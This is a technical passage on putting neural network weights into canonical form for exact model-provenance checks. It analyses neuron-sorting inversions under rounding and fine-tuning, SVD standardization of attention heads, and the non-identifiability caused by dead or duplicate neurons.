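$$\text{expected inversions} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int p^2 = \frac{n^2\,\delta}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int p(k)^2\,dk.$$

If the keys are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the integral is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi}\,s)$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{expected inversions} \approx \frac{n^2\,\delta}{2\pi s}.$$

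We can check this with the arctangent formula for sign flips, since an inversion is a change of sign in the difference between two keys. Each pair reverses with probability $\arctan(\delta/s)/\pi$, which is about $\delta/(\pi s)$ when $\delta$ is small. Multiplying by $n^2/2$ pairs gives the same result. The number of inversions therefore grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the number of sign flips grows linearly.

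The smallest gap follows from the same density. The expected number of pairs closer together than $g$ is about $n^2 g\int p^2$, and this reaches one when

$$g \approx \frac{1}{n^2\int p^2},$$

or $2\sqrt{\pi}\,s/n^2$ for normal keys. This is also the average size of the smallest gap.

The noise in these formulas is only the part of the norm change that differs from neuron to neuron. Shrinking all norms by 1% during fine-tuning, as weight decay might, causes no inversions.

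### A layer of 11,008 neurons

For example, suppose a layer has 11,008 neurons with 4,096 incoming weights each, the dimensions used in Llama 2 7B, and all the weights are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The norms are then close to $64\sigma$, with a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$. Their spread $s$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{2 \times 4096}$, or 1.1% of the norm.

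Saving the weights in bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits, typically changes a weight by about 0.17%. The norm changes much less, because some weights go up while others go down. To first order, changes $e_i$ in the weights $w_i$ change the norm by $\sum_i w_i e_i / \lVert w \rVert$. For normally distributed weights, this has a standard deviation of $0.0017 \times \sqrt{3/4096}$ relative to the norm, which gives $\delta \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$.

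That is small, but the norms are packed even more tightly. In the middle of the order, neighbouring norms differ on average by 0.00025%, while rounding moves each of them by 0.0045%, about 18 times as much. Near-ties are the normal situation here, and the formula gives

$$\frac{11{,}008^2 \times 4.5\times 10^{-5}}{2\pi \times 0.011} \approx 78{,}000 \text{ inversions.}$$

This is only 0.13% of all pairs, yet each neuron changes places with 14 others on average. Under the same assumptions, about 5% of the neurons end up in their original position.

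Rounding to a 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant bits, makes $\delta$ smaller by a factor of 65,536 and lowers the expected number of inversions in such a layer to 1.2. Even at this precision, exact matching is unreliable because a single inversion makes it fail.

Having more weights per neuron doesn't help, because it reduces the rounding noise in the norm and the spread of the norms by the same factor. The ratio $\delta/s$ therefore stays at about 0.004.

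The norms in trained networks are usually more spread out than this model assumes, since training strengthens some neurons more than others. With a spread of 20% and everything else unchanged, the results improve considerably:

| Spread of the norms | Average smallest gap, relative to the norm | Inversions after rounding to bfloat16 | Inversions after rounding to 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | $3.2\times10^{-10}$ | 78,000 | 1.2 |
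| 20% | $5.9\times10^{-9}$ | 4,300 | 0.07 |

At 32 bits, most such layers would now keep their order, but at 16 bits about half of the neurons would still change position. No realistic spread would solve this, because the norms would need a standard deviation about 870 times their average to bring the expected number of inversions in bfloat16 down to one. A narrow layer is much safer. With the 20% spread, the expected number of inversions stays below one for up to about 170 neurons.

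Light fine-tuning disrupts the order more than rounding does. If fine-tuning adds independent noise to every weight, with a standard deviation 1% as large as that of the weights, the formula gives about 273,000 inversions at the 1.1% spread.

### Do other keys do better?

The formula can also compare sorting keys, because the number of inversions depends on the noise in a key relative to its spread. For normal weights and the same 1% noise, sorting by the sum of the incoming weights gives about 193,000 inversions, against 273,000 for the norm. The sum has 64 times the noise of the norm but about 90 times the spread. Sorting by a single weight, or by a bias distributed like one, also gives 193,000. Sorting by the largest weight gives the most inversions, roughly 650,000, because the largest of 4,096 normal draws is nearly the same in every neuron.

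All of these numbers are far too high for an exact match. The ranking also may not hold for trained networks, because a trained neuron can have a few weights that are much larger than the rest, which would make the largest weight a better sort key than the model predicts.

Rounding can reverse the order of two neurons sorted by norm, but if they are sorted by a single parameter, such as the bias, it can only make them tie. With 11,008 normally distributed biases, rounding to bfloat16 leaves about 54,000 pairs tied. A tie-breaker unrelated to the lost digits puts about half of these pairs in the wrong order.

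Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that ties can occur on a computer but call their probability extremely small. That is reasonable for a narrow layer at high precision. But in a layer of 11,008 neurons sorted by first weight, normally distributed weights stored at 32 bits would produce 0.8 tied pairs on average, so at least one tie is more likely than not.

### Computing the keys in 64-bit precision

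The errors so far have come from how the weights were stored. A checker that computes the keys carelessly can add more errors, even when the two files contain exactly the same numbers in a different order.

A norm stored as a 32-bit number can take only certain values, spaced 6 to 12 parts in a hundred million apart. This spacing is about 200 to 400 times the smallest gap in the worked example with the 1.1% spread, so after rounding, between 90 and 180 pairs of neurons would have exactly equal norms even though their true norms differ.

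A reordering of the previous layer causes more trouble, because it changes the sequence in which the program adds the squares. With plain one-after-another addition of 4,096 squares in 32-bit arithmetic, the resulting error in the norm is about 5 parts in ten million. Two computations with independent errors of this size would disagree on the order of roughly 1,100 pairs. The checker would then report a difference between two files that really are reordered copies of each other. (Many numerical libraries add in blocks, which reduces the error, but the block size can vary between machines.)

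In 64-bit arithmetic, the errors are smaller by a factor of about 500 million, and the expected number of disagreements falls to around two in a million. The checker can remove the remaining risk by sorting each neuron's squares by size before adding them, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the previous layer. Using 64-bit arithmetic adds little overhead, because only the keys need it and the weights can stay in their original format.

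Higher precision doesn't restore information lost in earlier rounding. If a copy of the weights has been rounded to bfloat16, its norms differ from the original's, and sorting by them can still put neurons with nearly equal norms in the wrong order, even if the norms are computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Sort orders in trained networks

De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, tested sorting on a trained image classifier. They were interested in watermarks, which are signatures that an owner hides in particular weights. Reordering the neurons moves a signature without removing it, so the owner needs a way to restore the original order. Their main example was VGG-16, a standard image network, trained for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the percentage of neurons that a method returned to their exact original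 positions in one middle layer, which has 512 neurons in the standard design.

First they ranked the neurons by another norm, the sum of the absolute values of their weights. These norms lay roughly between 35 and 45, and the smallest gap was around $10^{-5}$. The gap formula gives a similar value, an average smallest gap of $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ for 512 normally distributed keys with a standard deviation of 2. The norms were also more spread out than in the model with normal weights, where nearly all of them would be within 2 of the average.

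They then stored the weights with fewer and fewer bits. The ranking broke down before the network's classification error began to rise. A developer with no intention of disguising a model can therefore scramble its sorted order just by compressing it, even when the compression doesn't reduce accuracy.

Next, De Sousa Trias and colleagues tried to separate the keys better by searching for an artificial input to the layer that would make the neurons' responses as different as possible. They then ranked the neurons by the size of their response. The smallest gap was now greater than 1, compared with $10^{-5}$ before. But after 1% more training (half a pass through the data), the ranking put only 10% of the neurons in their original positions.

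They take this as a sign that neurons can respond similarly to the same input and so trade places easily. The inversion formula suggests another reason. An input strong enough to push the responses far apart also magnifies the effect of every change in the weights, so $\delta$ can grow along with the gaps. We can therefore learn little from the size of a gap without knowing how far the keys move.

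Exact position is a strict measure, because one neuron that moves from the end of the list to the front shifts all the others by one place. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the order had become random. In the bfloat16 example, only 5% of neurons keep their exact position, but 99.9% of pairs of neurons stay in the same order. The strict measure is the right one for an exact match, but a looser comparison could still use much of the ranking.

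A separate learned input for every neuron survived all the modifications they tried, but storing these inputs took more space than storing the model. They finally stopped ranking the neurons and matched each one to a neuron in the original model by cosine similarity, which requires access to that model.

Laurent and colleagues measured how the sorted order changes while a network is training. At each step they sorted the neurons, and then compared the order with that of the next step using Kendall's rank correlation,

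$$\tau = 1 - \frac{4I}{n(n-1)},$$

where $I$ is the number of inversions. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it is completely reversed. They tried several keys and found the largest weight the most stable, in contrast to the ranking under normal weights. Part of the explanation may be that OptuNet, one of their two networks, is tiny: with few weights per neuron, the largest weight varies much more from neuron to neuron.

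In OptuNet, the order rarely changed, and the changes clustered around a few unstable moments. In the larger ResNet-18, it changed a lot while the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, was high. In both networks, the order had nearly settled by the last phase of training.

This is mildly encouraging for a checker, since fine-tuning usually takes small steps too, but a correlation near 1 is weak evidence in a wide layer. The 78,000 inversions in the bfloat16 example correspond to $\tau = 0.997$. Ten inversions per training step would keep $\tau$ between consecutive steps above 0.999999, but over thousands of steps they could add up to a very different order.

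Sorting can be useful even when the order is only roughly right. *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations* (Ganju, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses it to infer facts about a network's training data from its weights. The attack trains a second classifier on the weights of many networks, some trained on data with a certain property and some on data without it. Sorting makes this classifier's input more consistent, whereas with neurons in arbitrary order it would have to learn the same pattern in every possible arrangement.

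According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the sort key was the sum of each neuron's weights, and sorting beat the unsorted baseline on all four datasets, which included census records, handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. Treating each layer as an unordered set of neurons did even better, with accuracies from 85% to 100%. Another survey, *Inference Attacks* (2024), reports that removing the dependence on neuron order raised the lower end of the accuracy range by 30 percentage points and the upper end by 27. In an earlier master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), Ganju also compared sorted weights with graphs and sets, and found sets the most effective.

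Such a classifier can tolerate misplaced neurons because it only looks for statistical tendencies across many networks. Someone trying to show that one particular file descends from another cannot average out such errors, and even one pair of neurons in the wrong order changes the hash.

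## Standardizing attention heads with the singular value decomposition, and repeated singular values

Rescaling or reordering neurons leaves the direction of each neuron's weights recognizable. The corresponding directions in an attention head are not fixed, because any invertible $k \times k$ matrix can mix the $k$ numbers in its queries and keys. With $k = 128$, as in Llama 2 7B, that gives 16,384 free parameters per head for queries and keys, and another 16,384 for values and outputs. A canonical form therefore has to choose a whole set of axes for each head, usually from the singular value decomposition.

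Let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have $d$ rows and $k$ columns, where $d$ is the number of activations that the head reads (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). For two positions with activations $x$ and $y$, written as rows, the attention score is, up to a constant factor,

$$(xW_Q)(yW_K)^\top = x M y^\top, \qquad M = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

Every choice of axes gives the same head product $M$, so a checker can compute $M$ and split it into two factors by a fixed rule.

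### From the head product to standard factors

The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, which is the first picture offered in *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*. (Reflections count as rotations here.) In symbols,

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, as do the columns $v_i$ of $V$. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ sit on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. For a head, the score becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i (x \cdot u_i)(y \cdot v_i)$: the head measures one position along $u_i$ and the other along $v_i$, multiplies the two numbers, and weights the result by $\sigma_i$. At most $k$ singular values are nonzero, so $k$ terms are enough.

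The standard factors share each singular value equally between the two sides:

$$W_Q^* = U\Sigma^{1/2}, \qquad W_K^* = V\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, use the same split to find out which directions a head actually needs.

For example, take a head with $d = k = 2$ and

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\; W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

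Both pairs have the product $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, with singular values 4 and 1, and both end up with $W_Q^* = W_K^* = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$.

The equal split also has the smallest total norm of any pair with the product $M$, so it extends the balanced rule for neurons. The sum of all squared weights is $2\sum_i \sigma_i$, which is 10 in the example, compared with 19 and 36 for the two original pairs. Weight decay pushes training towards this smallest norm. It can settle the scale of a head but not its axes, because multiplying both standard factors by the same rotation changes neither the product nor the total norm. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) therefore slightly overstates the effect when it describes weight decay as a bias towards one particular representative. The scale of actual models is consistent with this effect, since *Same Function, Different Gradients*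 finds that balancing the paired projections in eight public checkpoints takes factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

Decomposing the full $d \times d$ matrix would be wasteful. A cheaper method works with the factors:

1. Write $W_Q = Q_1R_1$ and $W_K = Q_2R_2$ using the QR decomposition, in which $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are triangular $k \times k$ matrices.
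2. Decompose the $k \times k$ matrix $R_1R_2^\top = A\Sigma B^\top$.
3. Set $U = Q_1A$ and $V = Q_2B$, and multiply the $i$th column of each by $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$.
4. Do the same for the value and output matrices, whose product is $W_VW_O$, starting from the QR decompositions of $W_V$ and $W_O^\top$.
5. Put the heads in order.

The method works because $M = Q_1(R_1R_2^\top)Q_2^\top$. It takes on the order of $dk^2$ operations instead of $d^3$, about 1,000 times fewer for a head in Llama 2 7B. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the internals of language models, uses nearly the same method. Its code for products of two matrices, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/FactoredMatrix.py* (2025), applies the singular value decomposition instead of QR to each factor and then decomposes the small matrix in the middle.

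### Biases and normalization layers

Before decomposing anything, the checker has to remove some weights that the function doesn't determine. One is the key bias. With biases, the score is

$$(xW_Q + b_Q)\cdot(yW_K + b_K) = (xW_Q + b_Q)\cdot yW_K + (xW_Q + b_Q)\cdot b_K,$$

and the last term is the same for every position $y$ that the head might attend to. The softmax, which turns a row of scores into attention weights that add up to 1, ignores a constant added to the whole row. Without rotary positions, $b_K$ can therefore take any value, and the checker should set it to zero. The query bias does matter. The checker can append it to $W_Q$ as an extra row, as if the input had one more activation that always equals 1, and then decompose as before. *Beyond Components* (2025) folds biases into the matrices of attention heads and MLPs in this way.

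Value biases need a different step. Because the attention weights add up to 1, a value bias adds the same constant $b_VW_O$ to the layer's output no matter where the head attends. Only the sum of these constants over all heads affects the function, so the checker can add that sum to the layer's output bias and set every $b_V$ to zero. The TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes the same procedure.

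LayerNorm, the normalization layer in GPT-2, subtracts the mean from the activations. After the checker has multiplied LayerNorm's learned scale into the next matrices, the activations that $W_Q$ multiplies sum to zero, so adding the same number to every weight in a column of $W_Q$ has no effect. TransformerLens removes this freedom by subtracting each column's mean. Models that use RMSNorm don't need this step because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean.

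Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that RMSNorm models instead have the freedom to rotate the activations passed between all the layers by a single matrix $O$, once the learned scales are part of the next matrices. This turns each head product into $O^\top M O$. The singular values stay the same, but $U$ and $V$ rotate, so the checker has to fix the shared rotation first, because standardizing every head separately won't make two files that differ by this rotation match.

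### Rotary positions and shared keys

For attention without rotary positions, the decomposition removes the right amount of freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that two sets of heads compute the same function only if they differ by a reordering and invertible changes of basis inside the heads. The theorem requires that all the matrices have full rank $k$ and that no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product. It still holds with the sinusoidal position encodings used in the original transformer, because these only shift the input.

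Rotary encodings restrict which changes of basis leave a head's scores unchanged. They divide the $k$ coordinates of a head into $k/2$ planes and rotate each plane by an angle proportional to the distance between the two positions. The score becomes $x W_Q R_D W_K^\top y^\top$, where $R_D$ is the rotation for distance $D$, and a change of basis cancels only if it commutes with $R_D$. Suppose a head has a single plane, and we double the first coordinate of the query and halve the first coordinate of the key. At distance zero, a query (1, 0) and a key (0.6, 0.8) have the score 0.6 before and after the change. At a distance where the encoding rotates the key by 90 degrees, the change takes the score from −0.8 to −1.6.

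Only one rotation and one scale factor per plane remain free. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $k$ free parameters instead of $k^2$, or 128 instead of 16,384 when $k = 128$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that planes with equal frequencies can also mix with each other. In models that leave part of each head unrotated, any invertible mixing of the unrotated coordinates is still possible.

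Splitting $M$ into its standard factors would therefore change what a rotary model computes. Sanyal and colleagues use this split as an approximation for Llama 2 7B. When they shortened the heads in four layers their method had marked as redundant, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 5.47 to 5.58. The approximation may be accurate enough for locating redundancy, but a canonical form must preserve the function exactly.

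The smaller group does suggest a simpler rule. For each plane, let $A$ be the two columns of $W_Q$ and $B$ the two columns of $W_K$. The remaining transformations are

$$A \mapsto r\,A\,R(\varphi), \qquad B \mapsto r^{-1}B\,R(\varphi),$$

where $R(\varphi)$ rotates the plane and $r > 0$. The checker can choose $r$ to give $A$ and $B$ equal norms, and choose $\varphi$ so that the first row of $A$ has a positive first entry and a zero second entry. Biases turn and scale along with their columns, and here the key bias counts, because its effect on the score now varies with distance. The planes need no sorting, since each has its own frequency.

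This rule is fairly stable. If the weights are normally distributed, adding independent noise 1% as large shifts the chosen angle by a median of 0.3 degrees. The shift exceeds 6 degrees in about one plane in 200, when both entries in the deciding row are small.

Rotary encodings don't touch values and outputs, so the singular value decomposition remains the right tool for $W_VW_O$, with all the problems described below.

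When query heads share a key matrix and a value matrix (grouped-query attention), decomposing each head separately would give each its own standard key matrix, and the result would no longer fit the architecture. All $g$ heads in a group must use the same rotation for their values, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out, so the checker can place their output matrices side by side and decompose

$$W_V\,\bigl(W_O^{(1)} \;\; W_O^{(2)} \;\cdots\; W_O^{(g)}\bigr),$$

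which still has rank at most $k$. Without rotary positions, stacking the query matrices on top of each other does the same for $W_K$. With them, the norm of $A$ in the plane rule has to cover the stacked queries.

### What the decomposition leaves open

Even where the plain form is valid, $M$ does not determine its standard factors completely. How much remains free depends on the singular values.

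If the singular values are all positive and distinct, the only freedom left is a sign for each direction. Replacing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ by $-u_i$ and $-v_i$ leaves $\sigma_i u_iv_i^\top$ unchanged, but flipping only one changes it. With 128 directions there are $2^{128}$ combinations of signs, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The checker can fix the signs by requiring, for instance, that the largest-magnitude entry of each $u_i$ be positive. This rule has the same jumps as the sign rules for tanh neurons, and a later section proves that no sign rule can avoid them.

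A repeated singular value leaves more freedom. If $m$ singular values are equal, any $m \times m$ rotation can act on their directions, as long as it is the same for $U$ and $V$. In the extreme case, the product is the identity matrix, which stretches every direction equally, so $W_Q^* = W_K^* = R$ is a valid standard form for every rotation $R$. The checker could add a rule for choosing $R$ from the entries of $U$, but the rule would apply only when the singular values are exactly equal, and an arbitrarily small change in $M$ can make them differ.

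Where a singular value is zero, $u_i$ and $v_i$ can be any unit vectors perpendicular to the others, chosen independently. This doesn't affect the equal split, because both vectors are multiplied by $\sqrt{0}$ and vanish. But if the checker keeps all the singular values on one side, with $W_V^* = U\Sigma$ and $W_O^* = V^\top$, the output matrix contains a row of length 1 that has no effect and can point in any unused direction. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) warns that signs and these arbitrary vectors both affect statistics computed from the factors.

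A zero singular value also means that two files with the same $M$ may lie in different orbits. If one column of $W_K$ is zero, the matching column of $W_Q$ can contain anything without changing $M$, and no invertible change of basis turns a nonzero column into a zero one. Such heads are the attention version of dead neurons, and the theorem that Tran and colleagues cite excludes them by requiring full rank.

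### Stable singular values, unstable directions

Exact repetition is rare in trained weights, but near-repetition is enough to cause trouble. Let $E$ be the change that a perturbation makes to $M$, and let $\lVert E \rVert$ be its largest singular value, which is the most by which $E$ can stretch a vector of length 1. Weyl's bound, from 1912, is

$$|\sigma_i(M+E) - \sigma_i(M)| \le \lVert E \rVert.$$

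Perturbing a matrix $M$ moves each singular value by at most the size of the perturbation, however close together the singular values are. Parusiński and Rainer (2026), in *Eigenvalue Stability of Hermitian and Normal Matrices*, give this bound for the eigenvalues of symmetric and Hermitian matrices. It also holds for singular values because the symmetric matrix with $M$ and $M^\top$ in its off-diagonal blocks has eigenvalues $\pm\sigma_i$. They also note that eigenvectors need not be continuous.

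The corresponding bounds for directions have the gap in the denominator. Chandler Davis and William Kahan proved one for eigenvectors in 1970, and Per-Åke Wedin extended it to singular vectors in 1972. Up to a small constant factor, the angle $\theta_i$ by which $u_i$ or $v_i$ turns satisfies

$$\sin\theta_i \le \frac{\lVert E \rVert}{g_i},$$

where $g_i$ is the distance from $\sigma_i$ to the nearest of the other singular values of the perturbed matrix, including zeros. If the checker knows only the gap $g$ in the original matrix, Weyl's bound lets it use $g - \lVert E\rVert$ instead. Once the perturbation reaches half the original gap, the result is $\sin\theta_i \le 1$, which is no restriction at all.

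A 2 × 2 matrix shows that the rotations really occur. Let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\varepsilon & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M + E = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\varepsilon & \delta \\ \delta & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original axes are the coordinate axes. Turning them by $\theta$ changes the off-diagonal entry of the perturbed matrix to $\delta\cos 2\theta - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\sin 2\theta$. The new axes are the ones that make this entry zero, so

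$$\theta = \tfrac12\arctan\frac{2\delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives:

| Change $\delta$ | Rotation of the axes | Movement of the singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.6° | 0.0000001 |
| 0.0001 | 5.7° | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 32° | 0.0006 |
| 0.01 | 44° | 0.0095 |

For $\delta = 0.001$, the standard factor $W_Q^*$ changes from almost exactly the identity matrix to

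$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.851 & -0.526 \\ 0.526 & 0.850 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The square root of the sum of squared differences is 0.77 for $W_Q^*$ and 0.0014 for $M$, almost 550 times smaller. $W_K^*$ has rotated in the same way as $W_Q^*$, so the product barely changes. Someone comparing the standard factors would conclude that these heads have little in common, although they assign nearly the same attention scores to every pair of inputs.

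A perturbation that lowers the diagonal entry 1.001 to 0.999 changes the sorted factor even more, because the two directions swap places in the order and each column turns by 90 degrees. Neurons with nearly equal norms can swap in the same way. In attention heads, the directions can also rotate partially, so that the new directions are mixtures of the old ones and no reordering restores them.

The plane that the two directions span is much more stable than the directions. How far it rotates depends on the gap between this pair of singular values and the remaining ones, so a checker could treat a close pair as one block and compare planes. Theus and colleagues avoid choosing axes by treating the products $M$ and $W_VW_O$ as the canonical representation of a head. They match the heads of two models by the distances between these products.

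### Singular values near zero

The equal split is also sensitive to small changes in singular values near zero, because the square root has infinite slope at zero. If a perturbation raises a singular value from 0 to $10^{-6}$, the corresponding columns of $W_Q^*$ and $W_K^*$ grow from length 0 to $\sqrt{10^{-6}} = 10^{-3}$, a thousand times the change in $M$. The same change to a singular value of 1 would lengthen the columns by about $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

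The perturbation alone determines the direction of the new columns, so two slightly different copies of the model can get unrelated, though short, columns there. The uneven split $W_V^* = U\Sigma$, $W_O^* = V^\top$ limits the change in $W_V^*$ to $10^{-6}$, but $W_O^*$ has a full-length row in that position, and the perturbation can turn it by up to 90 degrees. The checker could set singular values below some cutoff to zero, but a value just above the cutoff can then fall below it in a perturbed copy. With a cutoff of $10^{-6}$ and the equal split, this makes a column of length $10^{-3}$ appear or disappear.

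We should expect small singular values in trained heads. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for a head with product $M$ is $2\sum_i\sigma_i$, so a penalty on squared weights acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values. Such a penalty tends to push the weaker singular values to zero, whereas a penalty on their squares would only shrink them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) studies this effect in transformers.

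### How close are the singular values of a head with 128 directions?

If 128 singular values were spread evenly between zero and the largest, neighbours would differ by 0.8% of the largest value. The smallest gap matters more, and near-ties are less likely for heads than for neurons because a repeated singular value requires two coincidences, whereas a tie between two neurons' norms requires only one. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, and a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has a repeated eigenvalue only if its diagonal entries are equal and its off-diagonal entry is zero. Near-ties are therefore rarer than they would be among independent numbers, which physicists call level repulsion.

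Suppose a head has $d = 4{,}096$, $k = 128$ and independent, normally distributed weights, like a head before training. By random matrix theory, the singular values of $M$ lie between about 0.75 and 1.25 times their average. In the middle of this range, neighbouring singular values differ by about 0.3% of the average. The smallest gap is about 0.03% of the average, roughly ten times what it would be for independent numbers with the same spread.

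To see how far the directions turn, let a perturbation add independent noise to $W_Q$ and $W_K$, with a standard deviation $\eta$ times the typical weight $r$. For balanced factors, the typical turn of one direction towards a neighbour with singular value $\sigma$, at a distance $g$, is

$$\theta \approx \frac{\eta\, r\sqrt{\sigma}}{g} \quad\text{(in radians)},$$

as long as the result is small. Rounding to bfloat16 corresponds to $\eta \approx 0.0017$ and gives about half a degree for an average pair in the middle of the range and 5 degrees for the closest pair. About one head in 40 has a near-tie, that is, two singular values no further apart than the rounding typically moves their difference. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a model of that size would have around two dozen such heads. With 1% noise, as a stand-in for light fine-tuning, the average pair turns by 3 degrees and the closest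 pair by more than 20, and there is nearly one near-tie per head.

These rotations are far smaller than the Wedin bound allows. The rounding error in $M$ has size $\lVert E\rVert$ about 0.2% of an average singular value, which is not much less than the gap between neighbours, so the bound allows almost any rotation. But most of this error lies in the 3,968 directions that the head doesn't use, where it tilts each $u_i$ slightly without mixing it with its neighbours. The bounds describe the worst case, which could still occur if fine-tuning concentrates its changes on a few directions.

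Trained heads have more uneven spectra. In informal plots, their singular values decline smoothly, roughly along a power law, and no two look suspiciously close. This is reassuring about large rotations but says little about an exact match, since a gap of 0.1% would be hard to see in a plot. For illustration, suppose the $i$th singular value is $1/\sqrt{i}$ times the largest:

| Direction | Singular value | Gap to the next | Turn after rounding to bfloat16 | Turn after 1% noise |
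|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.29 | 0.002° | 0.01° |
| 64th | 0.125 | 0.00097 | 0.2° | 1.3° |
| 127th | 0.089 | 0.00035 | 0.5° | 3.1° |

The leading directions hardly move, and most of the instability is in the tail. Real spectra are less regular than this formula, so some pairs of singular values in the tail will be closer together, and their directions will turn further. A checker who wants to compare directions should start with the few that have the largest singular values.

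Sanyal and colleagues provide some evidence on how much of the tail matters. They removed more than half of the average head's directions in the layers their method flagged in RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model. The model's score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, changed by only 0.16 points. Their ranking multiplies each singular value by a measure of how much real text varies along that direction, so some of the removed directions may have had large singular values. Still, the result suggests that many of the axes a canonical form has to fix make little difference to what the model does, in which case training would do little to keep them in place.

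### Putting the heads in order

After standardizing each head, the checker still has to sort them. It can sort them by the norm of the head product, $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. This norm also works for rotary models, because the product at distance zero is unchanged even by the full group of basis changes (Bento, 2026, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*). The checker moves each head's query, key, value and output matrices together. With shared keys and values, it sorts the groups and then the query heads within each group, because a query head cannot move to another group.

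Sorting heads is much safer than sorting neurons because each layer has far fewer of them. A layer of Llama 2 7B has only 32 heads, or 496 pairs. The norm of $M$ also changes by only about 0.002% with 1% noise, since it averages over about half a million weights on each side. If the norms of the heads vary by 20%, the inversion formula from the previous section gives 0.016 inversions per layer, or about one for every two 32-layer models. For rounding to bfloat16, it gives about one for every eleven models.

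Two heads with the same query-key product attend to the same positions, so only the sum of their value-output products affects the layer's output. Weight can therefore move from one product to the other without changing the function, and no rule for ordering the heads can remove this freedom.

### The refactoring option in TransformerLens

TransformerLens offers most of this procedure as an option called refactor_factored_attn_matrices. The documentation describes it as experimental, and it is off by default. It is meant to make heads easier to interpret, on the theory that perpendicular directions may be more meaningful than the axes training produced. For queries and keys, it splits the singular values equally between the two matrices. For values and outputs, it puts them all in the value matrix, so the output matrix rotates the head's internal vector without changing its length.

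The January 2025 source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* stops with an error if the model uses rotary embeddings, because the query-key product then depends on position. This excludes Llama models, although the value-output half of the procedure would still be valid for them.

The option also doesn't produce a canonical form, even for the models it accepts. It doesn't choose signs or sort the heads, and it lets the numerical routine pick the axes for repeated singular values. It also appends the key bias to $W_K$ before decomposing, although the function doesn't depend on that bias. Two equivalent files with different key biases therefore get different factors.

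Identical weights may still give different standardized heads. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, which documents a related tool for extracting singular vectors from heads and MLPs, warns that numerical instability makes the output inconsistent across devices. Rounding differences are enough to rotate singular vectors whose singular values are nearly equal, and two routines can also return vectors with opposite signs. A checker who wants to publish hashes of standardized heads would have to specify the sign rule, the precision and the exact software.

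## Dead, duplicate and redundant neurons

Near-ties cause errors only when something perturbs the weights. Dead and duplicate neurons cause errors even in exact arithmetic, because they leave some weights free to take any value. Two files can then compute the same function even though no combination of rescaling, sign flips and sorting makes them match. (A zero singular value has the same effect in an attention head.)

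In a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, a gated neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has 8,192 incoming weights that don't affect the model's output.

### Sussmann's conditions

For a tanh network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j \tanh(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$, Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute the same function exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

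1. Some neuron has zero outgoing weights ($a_i = 0$).
2. Some neuron has zero incoming weights ($w_i = 0$), so it contributes only a constant.
3. Two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias: $(w_i, b_i) = (w_j, b_j)$.
4. Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases: $(w_i, b_i) = -(w_j, b_j)$.

A neuron is dead in the first two cases, and two neurons are duplicates in the last two. If none of these conditions holds, the network is irreducible, and choosing signs and sorting the neurons gives a single weight file.

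Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of meeting any of these conditions, but training can produce weights that do. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained many networks with one to five hidden neurons and no biases on a small regression problem. In 10% to 30% of the runs, at least two neurons ended up with identical incoming weights. Adding biases eliminated almost all of these cases.

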